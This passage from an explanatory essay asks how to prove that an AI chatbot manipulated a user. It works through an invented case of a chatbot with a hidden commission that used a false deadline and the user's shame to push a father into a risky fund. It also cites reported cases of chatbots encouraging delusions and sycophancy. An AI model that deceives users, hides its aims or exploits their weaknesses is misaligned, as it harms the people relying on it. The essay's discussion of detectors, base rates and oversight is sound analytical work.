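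More such cases are coming. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. A state that challenges a company's practices may not have to prove what the chatbot did to any particular user, but a person seeking damages for an injury normally has to prove what it did to them.

Psychiatrists have begun to publish individual cases too. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

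Her delusions disappeared after treatment in hospital and returned three months later. When doctors suspect that a drug caused a patient's symptoms, they look for a relapse after the patient starts taking it again. But by the time she relapsed, she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and continued her long sessions with chatbots, so we can't tell from the relapse which of the three was responsible.

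## Deciding whether the influence was manipulation or fair persuasion

Suppose the daughter has an email showing that her father distrusted robotics funds in May, and good evidence that he would have left his savings alone without the chatbot. The company can accept all of this and reply that its chatbot persuaded him with a good argument. To answer that, she needs a way to tell manipulation from fair persuasion. Philosophers have proposed several, which lead to different conclusions.

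### Four tests and their counterexamples

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which can occur even when the message is in plain sight. Defenders of this view point to graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking, but if the alcohol industry had secretly arranged the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the same pictures would be manipulative. This test works well for the chatbot's commission, because the father couldn't allow for an interest he didn't know about.

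Besides guilt trips and nagging, Klenk (2021) offers an advertising counterexample to the hidden-influence test in *(Online) manipulation*. A marketing expert approaching thirty sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how and why companies target her, yet starts to doubt whether she should stay childless. Defenders of the test reply that people who notice such pressure and could resist it have merely acted on a bad reason, while people who can't resist it have been coerced.

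Klenk also objects that the test makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then by this test no manipulation took place, although the salesman behaved as he would have with a more gullible customer. Separating attempts from effects removes some of this difficulty, since we can say the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

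Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. True statements can also count as manipulation under this test if they mislead. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who wants a 90-year-old patient to give up a treatment he considers futile. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky.

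Gorin argues, however, that people can manipulate with nothing but good reasons. Someone might plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months and give you sensible advice and true information until then to win your trust. If they had to leave the country before telling the lie, your beliefs would be true and you would have good reasons for them. But if you later read their diary, you could still reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you. A chatbot that gave excellent budgeting advice for weeks so that its user would later trust its tip about a fund would be a similar case.

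Noggle's test also does not easily account for nagging, which can succeed without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he proposed a single account of both pressure and trickery. His 2025 book treats both as influence that works by inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is giving in against your better judgement. Philosophers have not settled whether pressure works that way.

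Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On this account, people manipulate you if they want you to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows you any reasons for it. The test is whether they would have used the same method if it had shown you no reasons. A meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers send them to keep people using the app and would send them even if they gave nobody a reason to meditate. The future liar's good advice is also manipulative if its only purpose is to build trust.

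The test's drawback is its breadth. Parents who get a small child to bed by making bedtime a game may count as manipulators, and so may many shopkeepers. Klenk accepts this because, on this account, manipulation isn't always wrong. But the daughter could then prove manipulation without proving that the company did anything objectionable. She would also have to decide whose attitude matters, since different people may have trained the model, written its instructions and agreed the commission.

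A fourth approach is to check for harm to the person's interests. Anne Barnhill's definition is much like Noggle's, but it also requires that the person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in a way that is typically or probably against their self-interest. This distinguishes a false deadline that costs a man his savings from a false errand that gets a friend to her surprise party.

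Harm is a poor test of manipulation when the manipulator means well. A student whose teacher manipulated her into taking a course might be glad of the better career it led to and still object to how he did it. A test based only on harm might also miss manipulation by the chatbots that Shen and colleagues encouraged to use manipulative tactics for the user's good, such as pointing people to cheaper products.

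The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that no definition of manipulation will capture every case. In a 2025 book, he identifies manipulation by how closely a case resembles clear examples, with no sharp boundary. The relevant features include hidden methods, the use of psychological vulnerabilities and unwanted effects on the target. If he is right, an investigator should report each feature separately instead of combining them into one score, so that readers who prefer different definitions can use the same findings.

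### What an investigator can look for

An undisclosed aim should show up in the chatbot's instructions, the records of how the company trained it, or the company's contracts. The aim counts as hidden only if users couldn't be expected to guess it, whereas everyone knows that a shop assistant wants to sell something. The daughter's lawyer could survey a hundred of the chatbot's users, asking whether its owner earns anything from the funds it recommends. If ninety say no, the commission was hidden in practice, even if the terms of service mention it.

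Selective claims are harder to identify than false ones. Before reading the chat log, an independent adviser could list the facts a saver should hear about both funds, then mark which ones the chatbot mentioned. If it mentioned every advantage of the robotics fund and none of its main risks, that is good evidence of selection. How bad this is depends on what the listener expects. A barrister can leave out the other side's best points without misleading the jury, because the jury knows what barristers do. People who ask a chatbot for advice may expect more balanced advice than that.

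To show that the chatbot used a known weakness, such as her father's shame at having saved too little, the daughter needs the message in which he revealed it and evidence that the chatbot's later replies depended on it. An expert could send the chatbot the same questions many times, with and without that message. If the replies mention letting the family down only when the message is present, the chatbot is tailoring its appeals to the weakness. Personal details can also improve advice, so the expert would have to distinguish replies that use the father's age to estimate his pension from replies that use his shame to hurry him.

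Shen and colleagues treat hidden aims, exploited weaknesses and tailoring to the individual as signs of manipulation, though a case need not show all three. They separately judge how wrong the influence was by asking who benefits, how vulnerable the person was, how much power the influencer held and whether the person can undo the action. For example, a saver who was influenced to move money is wronged less if they can move it back the next day than if they have paid a large exit fee.

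### Asking again after full disclosure

Another approach is to tell people everything that was hidden from them and ask whether they still stand by their new opinion. If the father learns about the commission, the invented deadline and the omitted risks, and still prefers the robotics fund, the manipulation may have made little difference to his preference.

An experiment would have to separate the effect of learning about the aim from that of learning the missing facts. Suppose people rate the robotics fund at 40 out of 100 before talking to the chatbot and at 60 afterwards. The researchers randomly divide them into four groups, give each group different information and ask for another rating. Here are some invented results.

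| What people learn | New average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 59 |
| The owner earns a commission | 52 |
| The fund's worst years and full fees | 47 |
| Both | 43 |

Telling people the missing facts lowers the rating by 12 points, which means much of the chatbot's success depended on leaving them out. Telling them about the commission lowers it by 7 points, but this drop is harder to interpret because they may be sensibly discounting a biased source or may just be annoyed.

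No published experiment on AI persuasion seems to have tested whether people keep their new view after learning the AI's hidden aims, although this would be easy to add to existing designs. Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both explained the hidden aims to participants at the end. They could have measured how many people stood by their new view by asking for one more rating after the explanation.

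The test can make influence look fairer than it was, because people defend choices they have already made. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants even defended choices they had never made. A man who has told his friends about his new fund has an extra reason to stand by it. To estimate this effect, researchers could give the full facts to a new group before they form any opinion. If this group rates the fund at 38 and the people who learned the full facts later rate it at 43, about 5 points of the chatbot's influence may have remained after disclosure, even if those people believe they have corrected for it.

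Resentment distorts the test in the other direction, because people who discover a trick may reject advice that was good for them. Researchers could measure this using chatbots with hidden aims that benefit the user. If people abandon a cheaper and equally good product after learning that the chatbot steered them towards it, they are probably reacting to the trick rather than to the quality of the advice.

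The father is a poor subject for this test now, because he knows the fund lost a quarter of its value. His daughter could ask him to judge two unnamed funds using only the information available on the day he moved the money, though he might well recognise them. Even a sincere endorsement wouldn't prove the influence was fair, because the student who is glad she took the course would endorse the result of her teacher's manipulation.

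### Comparing AI with group deliberation

For political opinions, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests comparing how AI changes people's views with how balanced discussion changes them. Its standard for balanced discussion is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they survey the same people again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept that this is a fair way to change someone's mind about it.

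Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, clean energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 other Americans, who rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. About three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

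Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the general political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not detectable among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the proposals produced it. But the travel group was about a third as large, so the same association would have been harder to detect.

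Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings by 0.31 points, whereas the AI conversations left it about the same (a change of +0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more often than political opponents would have, but didn't test this.

The agreement is modest evidence that, across many proposals, these models moved average opinion in the same directions as informed discussion would have. Models that pushed people at random would be unlikely to produce it. But the agreement doesn't show that any particular conversation was fair, because a chatbot can use false claims or guilt to lead someone to the same conclusion as a balanced discussion. An average over dozens of proposals could also hide a strong push on one of them, perhaps the one that matters most to the company.

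Disagreement wouldn't prove manipulation either. A chatbot might supply an important fact that the briefing materials left out, or the facts might have changed since the poll. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one at a time, especially those that benefit the model's owner. Their experiment didn't include a deliberately manipulative model, so we don't know whether the benchmark would detect one.

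No one has held a deliberative poll on whether a 60-year-old should put his savings into robotics, but the daughter could give several independent advisers her father's details as they stood before the chat. If most of them also recommended the robotics fund, the chatbot's advice would look more reasonable, but the chatbot would still have given him a false deadline.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act requires

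A court applying the EU's AI Act wouldn't have to choose between the philosophers' definitions. Article 5 bans manipulation by AI only where several conditions hold together, all of which were already in the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Material distortion:** the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
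- **Impaired decision:** it does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Significant harm:** the decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The article therefore combines several of the tests above with a question about causation. The invented deadline in the father's case looks like a deceptive technique, and losing a quarter of his savings could be significant harm. He would also have to show that he wouldn't otherwise have moved the money, which may be the hardest part. The company couldn't defend itself just by saying it never meant to distort his behaviour, because the effect is enough. It might still argue that a tactic its model learned in training wasn't "purposefully" manipulative.

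The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that the guidelines aren't binding but are likely to influence courts and regulators, and that penalties for breaking the ban apply from 2 August 2025. *EU AI Act unpacked #24*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Commission's reading of the prohibited practices as notably broad and says that each case needs its own assessment. A company therefore can't rely on a list of forbidden phrases to stay within the law.

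According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines confirm that the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a system is released, except for testing in the real world. A laboratory can therefore study an unreleased manipulative model without breaking the ban, but a company that sold the same model to savers could not rely on this exception.

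### An honest agent with a random opinion

The honest AI agent in Anthropic's coin-flip trial is a hard case for all these tests, because the analysts usually followed it without knowing that a coin flip had determined its side.

| Test | Was it manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Analysts could see the arguments but not how the agent came to favour that side |
| Faulty mental state | Depends on the analyst | Some may have mistaken an assigned opinion for the agent's own assessment |
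| Carelessness about reasons | Probably not | The agent's instructions required honest arguments |
| Harm to interests | No | Competent analysts could have chosen either option |
| Endorsement after disclosure | Unknown | It depends on whether analysts would keep their choice after hearing about the coin |
| Comparison with deliberation | No match expected | A coin can't follow the conclusions of balanced discussion |
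| Article 5 | Probably not banned | Choosing one defensible method over another is unlikely to cause significant harm |

The verdict on carelessness is uncertain because it depends on why the company required honest arguments. The agent passes if the company wanted analysts to see real reasons, but fails if the company chose honest arguments only because they worked better than lies, even though the analysts would read the same words in both cases. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a politician argues persuasively for popular policies only so that she can win office and pursue an unpopular one. Gorin considers her manipulative even though the policies may be good and the arguments sound.

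The verdict on harm could also change if a company let its commercial interests, instead of a neutral coin toss, decide which method the agent argues for. The agent could argue just as honestly for whichever method makes the company's product look best. Each analyst's choice would still be defensible, but together the choices would favour the company, and people relying on the results could be harmed.

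Noggle's test depends on why an analyst followed the agent. If she checked its argument for measuring yield per hectare and found it sound, she had a good reason for her choice. If she followed it because she assumed it had compared both options and preferred this one, she relied on a false belief about where its opinion came from. Researchers could estimate how common the second case was by repeating the trial and telling half the analysts in advance that a coin flip decides which option the agent argues for. If those analysts followed the agent much less often than the rest, much of its influence came from its apparent impartiality. If they followed it just as often, the arguments were probably enough, and the case for calling the influence manipulation would be much weaker.

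## Turning imperfect evidence into a verdict when manipulation is rare

Nobody can investigate every chatbot user as thoroughly as the daughter is investigating her father. A company with a million users would have to start with a quick test, such as a program that scans transcripts. If manipulation is rare, most of the test's flags could be false alarms.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose the chatbot has manipulated 1 in 1,000 of its million users, and the test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which would beat most of the detectors described so far. The test flags 900 of the 1,000 manipulated users. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 people. Only 900 of the 50,850 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

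If the chatbot has manipulated 1 user in 10 instead, the same test flags 90,000 people rightly and 45,000 wrongly, so two-thirds of its flags are right. Bayes' rule puts this calculation into a formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, gives odds of 1 to 999.

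Odds after a flag = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Statisticians call the last part the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more often the test flags manipulated people than others, here 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999 (1.8%), and odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9 (67%). The base rate must be above about 1 in 19 for a flag from this test to make manipulation more likely than not.

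A human observer would do much worse if people recognise manipulation about as well as they recognise lies. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the daughter thought there was a 10% chance that the chatbot had manipulated her father, she should raise it only to about 12% if such an observer suspected manipulation, and lower it only to about 9% if the observer did not.

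### Spies among 10,000 employees

US government laboratories have faced the same problem when screening their staff for spies with the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as heart rate during questioning. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) presents calculated results for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, at two cut-offs for failing the test.

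| | Cut-off set to catch most spies | Cut-off set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The stricter standard for failing someone classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but lets eight of the ten spies pass.

These figures are based on a polygraph test in which a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The National Research Council thought that real screening was less accurate. It concluded that the laboratories shouldn't rely on the test to find spies, and that a failed test should at most lead to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee.

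Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. An investigator looking into manipulation has no definitive test either, but can check the chat log, the chatbot's instructions and dated messages.

### Where a base rate can come from

No one has measured what share of chatbot users an AI has manipulated. Several published figures are for related quantities, but none of them is the base rate for manipulation.

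OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often Claude is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or praises people too readily. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI, two apps people use for companionship. The table shows their figures beside the one from Sharma and colleagues.

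| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in a given week who show possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages that show it | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Anthropic | Conversations seeking personal guidance in which Claude was sycophantic | 9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated conversations with at least one sign of emotional overreliance | 63.2% |
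| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated conversations with visible harm | 10.5% |

The 63.2% is more than 400 times the 0.15%, although both concern emotional dependence on a chatbot. Much of the gap comes from differences in who took part and what was counted. People choose companion apps for emotional company, whereas many people use ChatGPT for homework or code. The donated chats also came from volunteers, the 167 of 303 people in the original survey who agreed to share them. A conversation counted if it contained a single sign of overreliance, though only 9.8% of the users' messages contained one.

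Even within one product, the rate depends on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all conversations, so an average that includes it would be a poor base rate for a man asking about his retirement.

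Figures like these also include the classifier's mistakes. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a small screening model passed 110,233 conversations to a larger one, which rated roughly 1,140 of them as severe for distortion of reality. If the larger model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, about 1,100 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. The researchers checked its ratings against a person's on 50 conversations, far too few to tell a 1% error rate from zero.

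Summaries of the flagged conversations describe some disturbing exchanges, so the flags are probably not all false alarms. The true rate could also be higher, because in a separate check the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

None of these figures measures how many people were manipulated. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed a person's mind, and suggests following up with people after they receive guidance.

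A company could get closer with an experiment. Suppose its chatbot has a hidden instruction to promote the robotics fund, and the company removes the instruction for a random group of users. If 15% of users whose chatbot kept the instruction buy the fund and 10% of the others do, then the instruction led between 5% and 15% of the users exposed to it to buy the fund. Someone would still have to judge whether this influence was manipulation, but the experiment would give a range for how many people's decisions had changed.

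Another option is to investigate a random sample of users in depth. This is slow, and even if investigators examine 300 people and find no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

The daughter should use the base rate of manipulation among people as much like her father as possible, such as users of the same chatbot who asked about investing. But she mustn't count the same fact twice. If she chooses a high base rate because this chatbot has a hidden sales instruction, she can't then treat the instruction as further evidence that the chatbot manipulated him.

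Without a good estimate of the base rate of manipulation, it is better to try several. A flag from our test is right 1.8% of the time if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, 15% if it is 1 in 100, and 67% if it is 1 in 10. The exact base rate matters only if the sensible response changes across that range, in which case choosing the base rate effectively determines the verdict.

### Why balanced experiments flatter a test

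Researchers usually test a detector on a sample in which about half the people or conversations are manipulated, because waiting for rare cases would be expensive. In such a sample, 95% of the flags from our test would be right, but the share would be much lower among a company's million users, where manipulation is rare. GPT-4 Turbo's flags on film dialogue likewise became much less reliable outside the test set.

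We can correct for this by applying a realistic base rate to the sensitivity and specificity from the experiment. However, the experiment may overstate specificity. Participants typically talk either to an AI instructed to manipulate them or to a neutral one. Ordinary users' logs also contain clumsy sales pitches, heated arguments and role-play, which a detector developed without such examples may mistake for manipulation. The National Research Council thought that laboratory studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy partly because people and procedures vary less in a laboratory than in practice.

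Some tests err in the other direction. OpenAI chooses test conversations that are likely to make its models respond badly. That makes sense for improving a model, but OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

We need to measure a test's specificity on ordinary users, and when manipulation is rare, that specificity has to be extremely high. If manipulation affects 1 in 1,000 people and sensitivity is 90%, at least half the flags will be right only if the test wrongly flags no more than 0.09% of people who haven't been manipulated. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test about 3,300 such people and get no false alarms. They would also need a way to know that none of the 3,300 had been manipulated.

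### Estimating how common manipulation is from the flags

A test that is unreliable for individuals can still help estimate how many people have been manipulated. The share of people it flags is a bad estimate, as Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed for disease, but we can correct it.

Suppose our test flags 6% of users. It would flag 5% if the chatbot had manipulated nobody, and 90% if it had manipulated everybody. The 6% lies 1 point along that 85-point range, so the estimate is 1/85, or about 1.2%. In general:

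Estimated base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimate doesn't identify the people affected. If 6% are flagged and 1.2% were manipulated, about 18% of the flags are right.

The correction relies heavily on the specificity. Here is what the same 6% would imply with different assumptions, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated share manipulated |
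|---|---|
| 99% | 5.6% |
| 97% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 94% | 0% |
| 93% | −1.2% |

An error of two percentage points in the assumed specificity can almost triple the estimate or make it negative. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, usually because of the assumed specificity, but the 3.4% estimate could be just as wrong and still look plausible. Sensitivity matters much less when few people have been manipulated. Lowering it from 90% to 70% would raise the estimate only from 1.2% to 1.5%.

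Measured error rates help only if they come from a large enough sample. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Twelve women (5.3%) tested positive, and the corrected estimate is 2.4%. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from below zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty arises because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

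Researchers now use the same correction when the judge is a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the model's error rates from examples that people have labelled. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge of product and film recommendations. The judge's specificity for the film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

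Using error rates measured in another setting is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI judge mark biology answers from two language models. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Error rates measured for a manipulation detector on one company's chatbot could be similarly misleading when applied to another's.

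A very low flag rate doesn't necessarily mean that manipulation is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in AI agents that handle transactions, and argues that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common faults are. That is slightly overstated, because if a detector really caught a fifth of all manipulation and flagged nobody among a million users, manipulation would have to be very rare. But the detector may catch a fifth of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, which nobody included when measuring its sensitivity.

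Uncertainty about specificity also makes it harder to know how likely an individual flag is to be right. An early survey of Covid antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, used a test whose specificity was probably between 98.8% and 99.8%. Despite that narrow range, *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the chance that a positive result was right could lie almost anywhere. Even if we fix the share of people with antibodies at 1% and the sensitivity at 82%, that chance is 41% at the lower specificity and 80% at the higher one.

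### Combining tests

Requiring two tests to agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company adds another test with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and counts only the people both tests flag. If the tests' errors are independent, both will flag 81% of manipulated users and 0.25% of the others. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a million users, they will flag 810 people who were manipulated and about 2,500 who weren't, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 1.8% to 24%.

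The company can give everyone the cheaper test first, then give the other only to the 50,850 people the first one flags. If missing manipulated users is the bigger worry, it can instead investigate anyone whom either test flags. That would catch 99% of manipulated users but raise nearly twice as many false alarms as one test.

The gain is smaller when both tests wrongly flag the same people. Suppose a user likes to swear at the chatbot and tell it dramatic stories. Two language models used to check the log might both misclassify it as manipulation by the AI. If 40% of the people wrongly flagged by one test are also wrongly flagged by the other, instead of 5%, about 20,000 false alarms will remain, and only 4% of the people flagged by both tests will have been manipulated.

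That much overlap is realistic. The correlation between the tests' false alarms is 0.37, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. Together, the nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

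*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that the accuracy of two tests combined can't be worked out from studies of each test alone. Researchers have to run both tests on the same people. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* suggests that independence is more plausible when tests examine different aspects of a disease. In manipulation cases, a dated email and the chatbot's hidden instructions are more likely to fail for different reasons than two readings of the same log.

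The daughter can use odds to combine the evidence about her father. Suppose the chatbot manipulated 1 in 20 of the users who bought the robotics fund, so the odds that it manipulated him start at 1 to 19. His log contains a false deadline. Suppose such deadlines appear in 50% of the manipulated buyers' logs and 5% of the others'. The deadline then multiplies the odds by 10, which makes them 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

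He also moved the money the day before the deadline. The timing isn't independent of the deadline, so she has to ask how common it is among people who saw one. If 60% of the manipulated buyers who saw a deadline moved their money the day before it, and 20% of the other buyers who saw one did, the odds that he was manipulated triple to 30 to 19, or 61%.

With ratios of 10 and 3, manipulation comes out more likely than not, but with ratios of 5 and 2, the probability is only 34%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, so the calculation can't settle the case. She can still use it to see which facts matter most and which assumptions the company is likely to attack.

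### Setting a threshold from the costs

How sure we need to be depends on what we intend to do. Acting on a false alarm does some harm, and acting on a real case does some good. It is worth acting when:

Odds of manipulation > harm of acting on a false alarm / good done by acting on a real case

If the harm and the good are equally large, the probability has to exceed 50%. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, it has to exceed 90%. If the good is 100 times as large as the harm, 1% is enough.

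Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. In the polygraph table, moving from the cut-off that limits false alarms to the one that catches most spies finds six more spies but wrongly fails 1,559 more employees. That is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a spy is more than about 260 times the harm of wrongly failing a loyal employee. People may disagree about whether it is, but the choice of cut-off should depend on that comparison.

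We should weight the benefit of acting by the chance that the action works. Suppose successfully warning a manipulated user does as much good as 100 needless warnings do harm. If every warning succeeded, we should warn anyone whose probability of manipulation was above 1%. A flag from our test, which indicates a 1.8% probability, would be enough to justify a warning. If only one warning in ten succeeded, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and the flag would no longer be enough.

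### A gentle check-in or the loss of authority

Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could periodically check in with users, and OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. After a week of questions about funds, the father's chatbot could have offered to list the robotics fund's fees and worst years, or suggested that he show the plan to someone he trusts. Either step would be useful even to a user who had not been manipulated, so a false alarm would do very little harm.

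Needless check-ins do little harm individually, but the harm can add up when a company repeats the test. If it tests everyone weekly and its errors are independent from week to week, a 5% false-alarm rate means that 93% of users who haven't been manipulated will receive at least one needless check-in within a year. People who see many needless warnings may stop reading them. Nguyen and colleagues argue for stepping up the response as worrying patterns recur and accumulate, instead of reacting to a single sign. This should reduce false alarms, but by less if the same talkative users keep triggering the detector.

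Taking away someone's authority to decide requires far stronger evidence. An employer might bar a reviewer from approving payments, or a family might ask a court to put someone else in charge of a father's savings. A mistake could end the reviewer's career or take away the father's independence. With the earlier figures, even two independent flags would leave a 76% chance that the person hadn't been manipulated.

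Mistakes may also be more common for some groups than for others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups can react to a polygraph in ways that resemble lying. Likewise, a manipulation detector might wrongly flag people more often if they are lonely or write in a second language. Its overall false-alarm rate wouldn't reveal this, so anyone using it for serious decisions would have to check each group separately.

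Even proof of manipulation wouldn't by itself justify taking away someone's authority to make decisions. A man who was tricked by a chatbot into one bad investment may still be able to make his next decision, especially once he knows about the trick. His ability to manage his own money needs a separate assessment.

There are usually better options between these extremes. A bank could hold a large transfer for a day and ask the customer to confirm it. An employer could have a second person review the payments an AI system recommended. Both steps protect against a manipulated decision, leave the person in charge, and can be undone if the suspicion is wrong.
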